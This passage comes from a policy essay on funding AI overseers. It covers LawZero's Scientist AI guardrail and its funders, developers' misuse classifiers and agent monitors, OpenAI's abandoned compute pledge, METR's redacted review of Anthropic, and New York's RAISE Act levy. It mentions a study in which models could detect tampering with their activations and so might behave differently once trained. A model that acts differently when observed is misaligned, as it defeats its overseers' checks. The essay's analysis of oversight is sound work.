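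The case also rests on several conditions outside the theorem. The training records must not have been chosen to push the Predictor towards a harmful result. The designers must specify the right harm, and doing nothing must be the safe option, which it may not be for an agent running a hospital's power supply. Decisions that are harmless individually must not add up to serious harm. The argument does not cover attacks through misleading inputs, interactions between several Predictors, or deliberate misuse by people.

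The theorem does not cover honest error, which is the most important exclusion for a funder. An overseer with too little data or computing could fail to recognise the only copy of some customer records and let an agent delete it, without deceiving anyone. The separate argument that the Predictor will be accurate applies as data and computing grow without limit, and does not specify how much is enough. So even if the safety case is right, an accurate Scientist AI could need a frontier-scale training run.

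Experiments have not yet settled any of this. Bengio and colleagues leave testing their assumptions to future work, and they specify what preparing the data must achieve but give no finished procedure for doing it. LawZero's *Research* page describes an experiment on existing models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching parts of it off or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy.

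Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training, so a model that notices this might be able to tell when it is being trained and behave differently afterwards. This adds to the case for a new kind of overseer, but the experiment tested ordinary language models, not a Scientist AI.

### Where the money came from

Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, reported that LawZero had raised US$30 million at its launch in June 2025 and more than US$35 million by 25 August. The Gates Foundation made its grant between those dates. LawZero (2025) said the grant would support work on safety benchmarks and algorithms, but did not disclose the amount. The totals suggest about US$5 million, or less if other donors also gave that summer.

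Bengio and colleagues also thank the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Futures, Coefficient Giving, and public research funders in Canada and Britain for supporting their paper. US$35 million would pay for a small specialised monitor, but it is less than even the low end of the estimates for further training of an open-weight model.

Governments became involved early in 2026. In February, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Ottawa also signed a letter of intent to fund LawZero. An unsigned news summary, *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, quotes an unnamed source who put the sum under discussion at more than $100 million. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero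 as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reports that LawZero could not yet say how much it was seeking.

By July LawZero had about 40 staff. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, expected to have 100 within a year and well over 300 later, and wanted federal money partly for computing (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). On 27 July, LawZero announced a gift of computing from the chip maker Nvidia for training and evaluating parts of the Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026). The announcement doesn't include the amount of computing or its value.

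On 16 September, at the ALL IN AI conference in Montreal, LawZero (2026) announced joint funding of "up to" C$300 million from Canada and Germany. The money will pay for more researchers and computing, and LawZero also plans an office in Berlin. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, describes a dedicated computing facility in Canada, built through a partnership with two Canadian data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, adds that only part of LawZero's new computing infrastructure will be in Canada.

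Fortin gives one ceiling for both countries, but not each country's share, the number of years or any conditions. These details could matter as much as the total. The grant would be worth up to C$100 million a year over three years, but only up to C$30 million a year over ten, and most of the ten-year money would arrive after several more generations of agents. Because the total is a ceiling, the governments could also pay less, and the effect on LawZero's independence depends on what would lead them to do so.

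### How much training C$300 million could buy

C$300 million is US$216 million at an assumed exchange rate of US$0.72 to the Canadian dollar. The table shows how much computing that could buy at a rental price of US$5.02 an hour for each Nvidia B300, assuming 40% utilisation. Experiments and failed runs use most of a developer's research computing, so the last two columns show the size of the final training run if it received the same share as at MiniMax (22.6%) or OpenAI (9.6%).

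| Share of grant spent on computing | US dollars | Total FLOP | Final run at MiniMax's share | Final run at OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | $72 million | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| Half | $108 million | 7.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| All | $216 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

A frontier run in 2026 probably takes between 10^26 and 10^27 operations. LawZero could reach the bottom of that range only by spending about US$155 million, or 72% of the grant, on a single run that worked the first time. That would leave about US$61 million for salaries and everything else. If much of the training were reinforcement learning, at 10% utilisation, the same money would buy a quarter as many operations.

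One third is probably the most realistic of the three shares. If LawZero employed 100 people in the first year of the grant, 200 in the second and 300 in the third, at an average of US$250,000 a year each, staff would cost US$150 million, leaving US$66 million for everything else. The final run would then be about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the smallest frontier run, and the gap would grow each year as developers trained larger models.

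Nvidia's gift could change this, but it would have to be large. Nvidia would have to lend about 1,600 B300 chips for a year to match the computing that LawZero could rent with a third of the grant.

LawZero might also get more computation for its money by buying chips instead of renting them. Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre implies that US$72 million would build one of about 1.9 megawatts. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the centre would hold about 950 chips. Over four years they could perform 1.1 × 10^26 operations, more than twice what the same money would rent, though LawZero would also have to pay for electricity. But a single training run of 10^26 operations would take all the chips almost four years, and by then the agents that the model was meant to check would be obsolete.

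The grant is better suited to further training an open-weight model. The research computing costs between US$27 million and US$270 million, so a third of the grant would pay for a fairly ambitious version. LawZero's short-term plan is close to this. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that the immediate goal was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

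Running a frontier-scale overseer that read 10% of the output of one developer of Anthropic's size would cost about US$800 million a year, so the entire grant would last about three months. The grant can pay for developing an overseer, but somebody else would have to pay to run it.

Canada has spent a similar sum on a commercial developer. In December 2024 it promised C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models, to help it obtain computing power. The money was meant to help Cohere raise enough private capital for its partners to build a multibillion-dollar data centre (Government of Canada, *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere*, 2024). The government completed the investment the following March, as part of a C$725 million project (Government of Canada, 2025).

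LawZero's ceiling of C$300 million is 25% higher than what Canada gave Cohere, but it includes Germany's money. Canada would be giving LawZero more than it gave Cohere only if it paid more than 80% of the total. Each public dollar for Cohere was also part of a project worth three dollars, because Cohere has products to sell and investors can buy a share of its profits. LawZero is a non-profit with no shares to offer, so its computing budget may be little more than what its funders give it.

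### Whether LawZero is independent

According to Riehl, LawZero has said that it is a non-profit "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures". Non-profit status does protect it from market pressure, since it has no shareholders to demand a dividend or sell the organisation to a developer. It protects LawZero much less from government pressure, because a government can end a grant to a non-profit as easily as a subsidy to a company.

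If Canada and Germany pay in full, their US$216 million will be about 86% of the roughly US$250 million in cash that LawZero is known to have raised. Many professions see a threat to independence once 10% or 15% of an examiner's income comes from the party it examines. Those limits don't apply here because neither government is a developer, so on this point LawZero is better placed than an overseer that developers pay directly.

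Canada has put C$240 million into the AI developer Cohere, which Saine named as a company that might build LawZero's methods into its products. If the guardrail then blocked Cohere's agents often enough to annoy customers, Canada, as LawZero's largest funder, could have a financial reason to prefer a looser threshold for blocking. No one has reported such pressure, but a published agreement barring the government from influencing the threshold would be a sensible precaution.

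Nvidia has a different interest, because it sells chips to the developers whose agents the Scientist AI would check and gains when they deploy more agents. It might be happier with an overseer that made customers trust agents than with one whose findings persuaded governments to restrict them. The size of Nvidia's gift is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether LawZero could easily do without it.

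Sales could eventually bring LawZero more money than any of these gifts. Patriquin cites a forecast from Precedence Research, a market research firm, that annual sales of products for AI trust, risk and security will reach US$21 billion by 2035. If LawZero won 5% of that market, it would earn about US$1 billion a year, enough to run a frontier-scale overseer for one large developer at 2026 prices. Insurers' reluctance to cover losses from AI gives businesses another reason to buy such products.

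But customers would then be the main funders, and those who dislike delays may prefer a lenient guardrail. Ramadori answers that LawZero does not need the sales. He told Patriquin that if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought its product, the staff would still be "opening champagne bottles". His claim is believable while grants cover the salaries, but it would be harder to maintain if LawZero had 300 employees and a grant about to expire.

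Independence also depends on who runs the model. If LawZero checked actions on its own computers, it could keep control of the threshold and see when a customer ignored a warning. But many customers would probably prefer to run their own copy so they would not have to send confidential work to Montreal. LawZero's licence could forbid them to change the threshold, but LawZero would need access to their systems to check compliance.

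### Another powerful model

A model that accurately forecasts the results of actions is most of what an agent needs. Someone could write a short program that lists 1,000 possible actions, uses the Predictor to find the one most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out and repeats. The combined system would have a goal, even though the Predictor would still have none of its own. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not prevent people from using the Predictor as part of an agent.

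LawZero replies that the source of an agent's goals matters. Its *Research* summary divides agency into intelligence, the pursuit of goals and the means to act, and LawZero aims to increase the first while limiting the other two. Any goal would be in program code that an auditor can read, and the guardrail would check each proposed action. This is a real advantage over a goal hidden in billions of parameters.

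However, the guardrail protects the public only while a careful operator is in charge. A thief who copied the Predictor, or a dishonest customer with its own copy, could run it without the guardrail and give it any goal. The argument that the Scientist AI would be safe therefore depends on LawZero keeping the parameters secret. A non-profit with US$72 million for computing would have to defend them against the same attackers that target companies with far larger security budgets.

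The broader objection is that a project meant to reduce the danger from powerful models would create another powerful model. If developers' agents are more capable than the Predictor, a criminal gains little by stealing it. The risk grows as the Predictor approaches the frontier, where it would also be most useful as an overseer. LawZero also wants it to help with scientific research and drug discovery, and a model that can predict which molecules will cure a disease may also be able to identify poisons.

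LawZero's methods could also spread without being stolen, because Bengio and colleagues publish their designs. If the designs produce better predictions for the same amount of computing, developers could use them to build stronger agents, perhaps copying the parts that improve performance and leaving out the restrictions on training. Bengio and colleagues argue that these are hard to separate, because the same constraints are meant to make the Predictor both accurate and safe. If they are right, developers who copied the designs for performance would also make their systems safer.

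A narrower product, such as a small monitor that recognised attempts to delete data or move money, would be less dangerous because a thief would have little use for it. However, it would also miss harms that nobody had listed. Saine told Patriquin that LawZero might instead end up with a new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude. LawZero would then be a developer whose model was no longer oversight-only, and somebody else would have to oversee that model.

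### Public money with national aims

Canada's reasons for funding LawZero go beyond safety. Evan Solomon, its AI minister, said in a statement quoted by Riehl that investing in Scientist AI would strengthen "Canada’s sovereign AI capacity" and help ensure that AI develops "on Canadian terms". Alongside the February declaration, Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance. According to the Government of Canada, its purposes include reducing strategic dependence on technology from elsewhere and sharing economic benefits.

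The goals of sovereignty and oversight can lead to different choices. The agents that most need checking come largely from American companies, so a good overseer would have to work closely with those companies, while a sovereign AI programme might favour Canadian and German firms. A preference for domestic data centres could also leave LawZero with less computing power for its money if capacity were cheaper abroad.

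LawZero's general position is that AI should be "a global public good", the phrase it used when announcing the Gates Foundation grant, and that its non-profit form protects it from government pressure. Neither point addresses what happens if a funder declines to renew. LawZero has also adopted some of the governments' language. Riehl reports that LawZero believes the new computing would anchor critical AI infrastructure and expertise in Canada.

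Having two governments as funders helps a little. If one withdrew over an unwelcome finding, the other could keep the project going if its share was large enough. But both belong to the same alliance and want much the same thing from it, so they might lose interest together.

National interest may nevertheless sustain the funding. Most of the benefit of a good overseer would go to people outside Canada and Germany, which gives taxpayers in both countries a reason to let another country pay. But data centres, research jobs and less dependence on foreign technology benefit the country that funds them. The conflict would become serious if LawZero had to choose between a general model that Canadian companies could sell and a guardrail that mainly protected people elsewhere.

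## Developers that pay for their own oversight

Developers have far more money for an overseer than LawZero does. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends US$216 million on computing in about two days, as much as Canada and Germany have promised LawZero in total. Developers also control the chips, hold the records of what their agents did, and already train models to watch other models. Most overseers they have publicly described are small, and a frontier-scale one would cost much more. The developer would also have to keep paying for it even when its findings were inconvenient.

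### What developers run today

The most familiar kind is the misuse classifier, a model that reads a conversation and estimates whether the user wants help with something like a biological weapon. Anthropic's first published version, in 2025, increased the computing needed to serve its main model by about a quarter. A version from early 2026 adds about 1% because it relies mostly on probes. These are tiny classifiers that need almost no computing of their own because they use numbers the main model has already calculated while processing the text. If a probe flags a conversation, a larger model checks it.

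Google DeepMind found that its probes classified traffic at least as well as a language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probes passed 8% of the traffic on to the language model, the two together made fewer errors than the language model did when it read everything. At that cost, a developer can check every conversation, but only for harms that someone has listed.

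Developers also use AI to monitor the agents that work inside their own companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the non-profit evaluator METR private information about this monitoring for the pilot exercise in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic has since begun to publish some measurements itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company can oversee and interrupt its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

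The newest tools translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an autoencoder that compresses this activity into ordinary language, which a person or another model can read, and then tries to rebuild the activity from that text. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its live systems, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

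### What a developer can do that an outsider cannot

Probes and translation tools require access to the model's internals. LawZero's guardrail would judge an agent by its instructions, its situation and the action it proposed. A developer's monitor can also use the internal computations that led to the proposal, which may show a problem that the action alone does not.

A developer could also build a capable overseer for much less than an outsider could, by further training its own newest base model, whose initial training it has already paid for. The cost would be close to that of adapting an open-weight model, $47 million to $370 million per version, but the developer would avoid the six- or seven-month lag of open-weight models. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of the nearly $40 billion a year that Anthropic now spends on computing. The developer's staff also know the model and can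 retrain the overseer as soon as they find a fault, without negotiating for access.

Building the overseer and the agent from the same base model is cheaper, but the two may share that model's mistakes. If the base model learned that folders marked "old" are safe to delete, the agent might propose the deletion and the overseer might allow it. Training an overseer from scratch would reduce this risk. A developer could do this too, since a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy OpenAI's chips for less than two days.

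The main obstacle is managers' control over an in-house overseer, rather than technology or money. The managers who pay for it can give its chips to another team, postpone its next version or loosen its threshold before an important product launch, and outsiders might never find out.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to a new Superalignment team. The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Part of the plan was to use AI to help people evaluate other AI, so some of that computing power could have gone toward something close to an oversight-only model.

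Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team, which had lasted less than a year. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That month, Fortune cited people familiar with the team who said that it never got close to its promised share of computing and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) puts the team's share at 1% to 2%.

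How far OpenAI fell short of its promise depends on how one interprets it. Suppose the company had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and had 400,000 a year later. The table shows how many chips the team should have received under three interpretations, and compares each number with the 4,000 to 8,000 chips it would have had with 1% to 2% of the later total.

| Reading of "20%" | Chips owed | Share delivered |
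|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all chips, including new ones | 80,000 | 5% to 10% |
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, throughout the four years | 20,000 | 20% to 40% |
| A fifth of one year's use of the 2023 chips, spread over four years | 5,000 | 80% to 160% |

These chip numbers are invented. The people who spoke to Fortune clearly did not think OpenAI had kept its word, but the pledge had no schedule, no definition of what counted and no auditor, so it would have been hard for anyone, including OpenAI, to prove whether the promise was being kept. The team's members could complain or leave, but neither would have got them more chips.

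### A quarter of computing for safety

In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer ptd proposed raising the share and tying it to how capable models become. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) calls for developers to commit a quarter of their computing to safety by the time a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. According to ptd, nuclear plants often spend 20% to 30% of their capital costs on safety, and 25% is the midpoint of that range.

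The 205 also comes from a comparison with nuclear power. ptd compares the worst nuclear disaster, which caused $700 billion of damage, with a 2026 attack on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which caused $3 billion to $6 billion and which ptd considers arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. Going from 169 to 205 is therefore 7.2 doublings, or about 147 times the danger. An attack on that scale would cost between $440 billion and $880 billion, a range that includes the nuclear figure.

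ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified, and the result is very sensitive to it. If danger doubled every 10 points instead, models would not reach the nuclear figure until they scored about 240. The analogy with capital costs is also loose, because a nuclear plant's safety equipment stays in place for decades, while a developer can reassign a chip in an afternoon.

OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026. If a quarter of that went to safety, the $12.5 billion would be enough for a frontier-scale overseer. The most expensive version of an overseer trained from scratch would cost $7.4 billion, leaving $5.1 billion for running it and for all other safety work. If only 1% to 2% went to safety, the budget would be $500 million to $1 billion, which might just cover the cheapest version if OpenAI spent it on nothing else.

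Reserving a fixed share of chips for oversight takes them away from another use. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that can take them either from its customers or from research on more capable models. In the model, taking chips from research delays new capabilities, which gives safety work more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Taking them from customers avoids that delay, so it does less harm when customers stand to gain a lot from the better models.

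In one version of Gan's model, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and moving computing from serving customers to safety work early cuts that to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures depend on assumptions about how much a given amount of computing improves safety, which nobody has measured. Gan also finds that committing a constant share of computing before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also makes models more capable. This partly answers the objection that a developer should not reserve a quarter of its chips for an overseer it does not yet know how to build.

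*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers regularly disclose how they use their computing and that an independent auditor verify the figures, both of which OpenAI's pledge lacked. In the paper's hypothetical example, a developer uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research, 19% to serve customers, 4% for safeguard classifiers and 4% for other kinds of research. The plan's main aim is to slow development, so it would move most of the 64% elsewhere, raising the share for customers to 51% and the shares for classifiers and other research to 11% each.

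The same example shows why an auditor would need a definition of safety computing as well as access. The developer devotes 8% of its computing to safety if classifiers count and at most 4% if they do not. After the change, it devotes 22% with classifiers or 11% without them. A developer with a 25% target would have good reason to count its classifiers, along with any research that made its products more reliable.

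An oversight-only model is easier to audit than safety research in general because it has its own training run. An auditor can check the number of chips, the dates and whether the developer later sold the model as an assistant. A pledge to train one new overseer a year, using at least a tenth of the computing used for the developer's largest model, would be much harder to fudge than a pledge to spend a certain percentage on safety.

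### Tax credits

Governments could encourage this spending by paying part of the cost. Arbel proposes a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a credit for testing treatments for rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of such drugs in the following decades. Arbel argues that the drug companies already had plenty of money and that the credit changed what they spent it on. A safety credit could similarly influence which team a research director gives the next cluster of chips.

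With a 25% credit, a developer that spent $1 billion on an overseer would bear $750 million of the cost and taxpayers $250 million. That credit might be too small, because a developer that saves only $40 million in accident losses for each $100 million it contributes would need a credit of more than 60% to come out ahead. The orphan drug credit started at 50% of the cost of clinical testing, and Congress cut it to 25% in 2017.

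The credit would also subsidize money that developers would have spent anyway, including on the classifiers they already run. Limiting the credit to increases in spending would avoid some of this waste. A company with no taxable profit could only save an ordinary credit for later years, which may matter to Anthropic after its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026.

Arbel thinks the most serious objection is that safety research is hard to tell apart from capabilities research, since many safety scores rise whenever models become more capable. Arbel would use attestations and audits, and thinks it would be irrational for developers to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy when they already spend so heavily on capabilities. But a company could collect the money without an elaborate scheme, by labeling work it was already doing as safety research.

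A second credit would go to customers. Arbel suggests giving businesses a credit of, for example, 10% on each unit of text they buy from a certified AI system. If certification required an overseer to check the system's actions, taxpayers would in effect help pay the overseer's running costs. A research credit would leave those costs entirely to the developer. Neither credit would change who owns the overseer or sets its threshold.

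### METR at Anthropic

An overseer can refuse a developer's money and still depend on the developer for access. METR, the clearest example, takes no payment from AI companies and relies on grants and donations, but developers give it access and free use of their models. Its three main areas of work are capabilities, risk assessment, and monitoring, where it is developing ways to measure how well automated monitors work (METR, 2025).

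*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a hostile essay, argues that free use of models has cash value because it is what the developers sell. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof. The essay's claims about personal ties are better supported, since METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies.

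METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. Its May 2026 review concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). In October, Anthropic still announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

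The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, computing and staff numbers. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. It also notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

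METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

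Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. Without that right, the public might have assumed that the published evidence was all METR had seen.

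Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern is serious, because faster progress could increase the danger that METR was there to assess. But that is not a reason for Anthropic to decide what to redact. A government office with a duty of secrecy could have read the full evidence and ruled on each redaction.

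The assessment also showed how much a developer's public account can leave out. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a best estimate of just under 2 and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but concluded that the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

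That sequence is some evidence that an evaluator without power can still influence a developer, although Anthropic may have been about to make the announcement anyway. The terms have varied between reviews. For an evaluation in September, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit. For a review in October, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

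METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic publishes its own figures on how it allocates computing, but pledges like OpenAI's, which promise a share such as 20% or 25%, need someone outside the company to verify them.

Outsiders can also find faults that in-house teams miss. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

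Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place in banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic can dismiss METR. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wants Congress to subpoena the full report. A subpoena would cost developers and donors little, and it would provide the power to compel disclosure, which METR's donors cannot buy.

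### Paid assessors under California's SB 813

SB 813, a California bill that State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would give assessors more legal weight than METR has but less financial independence. As introduced, it would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers' safety practices. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would have a stronger defence in lawsuits over harm caused by its model. The bill offered assessors no public funding, so in practice they would depend on the developers that hired them for income.

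Only a few companies train frontier models. An assessor with five of them as equal customers would get 20% of its income from each, above the 10% or 15% that other professions treat as a warning sign. Developers could also choose among assessors, which would reward lenient ones. The attorney general could withdraw an assessor's designation, but would first have to notice that its standards had fallen.

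Fees on the scale of an ordinary audit would not pay for a large model. If five developers each paid $5 million a year, the assessor would have $25 million, about enough for a small specialised monitor. Each would have to pay $160 million to fund even the cheapest overseer trained from scratch. An assessor could instead refuse to certify a developer unless it trained and ran its own overseer to a standard that the assessor tested. The developer would then pay the full cost, unless it found another assessor without that requirement.

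## New York's compulsory charge on large developers

Certification under California's SB 813 would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked the assessors could decline to hire one. From 1 January 2027, however, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large developers to pay the running costs of the state office that supervises them. The sums will probably be small, and they will fund officials rather than a model. But the charge gives an AI overseer an income that developers cannot withhold, which neither LawZero nor METR has.

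### Who pays and how much

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the act in December 2025 and an amended version, S8828, on 27 March 2026. The charge is in the amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The charge applies to a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, if the company and its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total of operations. The act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

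An earlier draft from the New York State Senate defined large developers as those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment replaced a definition based on computing with the revenue test that California uses. Therefore, a start-up that spends $2 billion of its investors' money on training but has few customers pays nothing, even if its model is as dangerous as any other.

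The state's Department of Financial Services, which houses the oversight office, must charge the large developers "in pro rata shares". A pro rata charge normally works like this:

developer's charge = office's costs × (developer's size / combined size of all payers)

The act does not define size. The department could measure it by revenue or spending on computing, or it could count every developer equally. The office could settle the question by using its power to make rules.

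The act also sets no budget and no maximum charge. The developers pay whatever the office costs. If one of six equal payers left New York, the other five would each pay 20% more and the office would lose no funding. The main limit is political, because a state agency can spend only what the legislature allows.

The department already pays for all its work with charges on the companies it regulates, as its then superintendent told legislators (Harris (2025), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2026 Executive Budget*). Its other specialist teams give a rough idea of what the AI office might cost. More than 60 people oversee virtual currencies, and the department hired more than 25 to oversee the companies that manage prescription drug benefits. An AI office of 25 to 60 people, at $200,000 each including overheads, would cost $5 million to $12 million a year, which is less than Anthropic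 spends on computing in three hours.

The office is still new. In September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, a deputy director who had been head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration website on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

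A developer that fails to register, or to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The penalty for failing to pay the charge is "an amount equal to the assessments owed". If this is added to the original charge, a developer that refuses to pay owes double. The law firm DWT seems to read it as recovery of the unpaid sum (DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*), in which case refusing would cost little more than paying on time. But the act also makes payment a condition of developing or operating a frontier model in New York, and losing that market would cost a developer far more than either penalty.

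If a large developer breaks its own published safety framework, the attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A computing pledge like OpenAI's would therefore become enforceable if a developer wrote it into its framework. But the fine would be tiny compared with the cost of the chips, and the developer could drop the pledge by publishing a new framework and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

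### Whether the office could train a model

The office can use the money only for "administering the obligations imposed by this article", and most of those obligations concern documents. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. They must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, normally every three months. The office reviews the incident reports and, from 2028, writes an annual report.

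The office could probably use the charge to buy a small model that compares incident reports with the developer's framework, because officials would otherwise do that work themselves. A model that checks agents' actions would be much harder to justify, because the act gives the office no access to those actions. The office can require additional reports, but a report that arrives after the event cannot stop an agent from deleting a folder. If the office billed developers for a $1 billion training run, they would probably sue, with a good argument that training an overseer is not part of administering the act.

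The legislature would therefore have to amend the law, most simply by letting the charge pay for commissioning, training and running an overseer. Because much more money would be involved, the amendment should also specify how to calculate each developer's share and set a maximum. The overseer would have nothing to check unless the law also required developers to show it each proposed action before the action runs. The law would also have to require developers to stop when the overseer blocks an action.

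The amendment would also need to exempt whoever built the model. If the state paid a non-profit such as LawZero $1 billion a year to build it, that income could put the non-profit over the $500 million threshold. It might then have to register as a large developer and pay part of the charge that funded it. The state would not need an exemption if it built the model itself, because the act applies only to private persons and organisations.

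New York already charges one industry for research. A 2026 New York State Senate budget bill provides for the state's energy research authority to fund part of its research and development through a charge on gas and electric companies. An earlier version, listed in LegiScan's *NY A08808*, required the authority to refund any unused money to the companies in proportion to their payments. Legislators could copy that rule to reassure developers that the state would not keep the unused money if a training run failed or cost less than expected.

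The same earlier version let the charge pay for some of another department's climate expenses. Harris told legislators that the financial department's charges also help pay for firefighter training, newborn health screening and free vaccinations for children. These may all be good uses, but they show how easily an overseer's budget could shrink when the state is short of money. A separate fund that the legislature could spend only on the overseer would help, though a later legislature could repeal it.

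Developers do not have to pay for all of New York's oversight. The state is also opening a centre at Binghamton University to test frontier models. Governor Hochul announced it with a $30 million donation from Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and others (Spangler (2026), in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). The centre has $55 million in funding, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) reports that it will use computing from the state's Empire AI project. The $55 million is slightly more than the lowest estimate for adapting an open-weight model into an overseer ($47 million), but a small fraction of the cost of training one from scratch.

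### Raising $1 billion a year

A levy of $1 billion a year would pay for the cheapest overseer trained from scratch, at about $800 million for one version. The remaining $200 million would cover a quarter of the cost of checking 10% of one large developer's output. The rate that developers would have to pay depends on what the state charges:

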